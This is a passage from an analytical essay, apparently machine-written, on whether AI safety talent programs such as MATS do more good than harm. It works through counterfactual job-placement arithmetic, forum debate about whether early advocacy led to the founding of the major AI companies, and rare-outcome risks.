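| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | −20 | −30 | 70 |

If a program gets credit for every job its alumni hold, one with eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities appears to do more good than harm, unless a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. But most of the 80 people in safety might have worked there anyway. If the program adds only 20 of them, along with 5 capabilities researchers, that threshold falls from eight times to four. If it keeps people out of capabilities work, it does good no matter how harmful that work is.

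MATS's 2023 argument gives some support to the most favorable case. The typical MATS fellow was then a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and MATS believed that most fellows would have worked in AI regardless. Some of those now in safety might otherwise have built more powerful systems. But MATS recruited mainly through AI safety groups and forums, so many fellows were probably heading for safety already. Comparing fellows with people on the waitlist could settle this too, but it would need more people, because capabilities jobs are rare. To detect a difference between 5 percent of one group taking such jobs and 10 percent of the other, MATS would need about 435 people in each group, which would take the waitlists of roughly seven cohorts.

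Habryka's objection to company safety work changes the result further. Of the 80 safety jobs in the table, about 22 would be at for-profit companies if the split matched Kidd's figures. If those 22 people do harm, the program has 58 helpful alumni and 32 harmful ones. Even if the program gets credit for every job, it would then do more harm than good if each harmful job did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a helpful one did good.

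### The founding of the AI companies

A commenter on Bergal's post wrote that earlier efforts to interest people in the danger from AI had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought capacity-building had probably done far more harm than good so far if those companies count, but was not sure they should.

Habryka thought this was plausible but not obvious. Anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with benefits that are linked to it just as loosely. For him, the main benefit is a community that has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and that people now turn to when they want to know what to do.

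Bergal, who comments as abergal, agreed. She doubted that the companies had sped up AI so much that the world would have gained much useful time without them. She thought such a world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. She also expects new programs to speed up AI much less than the early efforts did, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons.

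Her point about the future is more convincing. When few people took advanced AI seriously, persuading one of them to start a company could change the whole industry, and that is much less likely now. Her view of the past is an intuition about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, and her team funds the kind of work in question. MATS is not responsible for the three companies, because all three predate it.

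Some people doubt that anyone can tell whether the overall effect is good or bad. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks the odds that his work does more good than harm are "worse than 51/49" but still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, goes further and questions whether people can weigh the benefits against these harms without being arbitrary.

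Rare outcomes are a large part of what makes the programs' effect hard to judge. Kidd thinks most safety startups would struggle to do significant harm, except for a new frontier AI company. Suppose each fellow had a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding one, and the company did as much harm as 5,000 safety careers do good. The average harm per fellow would then equal the good done by five safety careers, more than any fellow in an ordinary safety job could offset. Yet there would be a 53 percent chance that none of MATS's 631 fellows had founded such a company, in which case the program's career data would look excellent.
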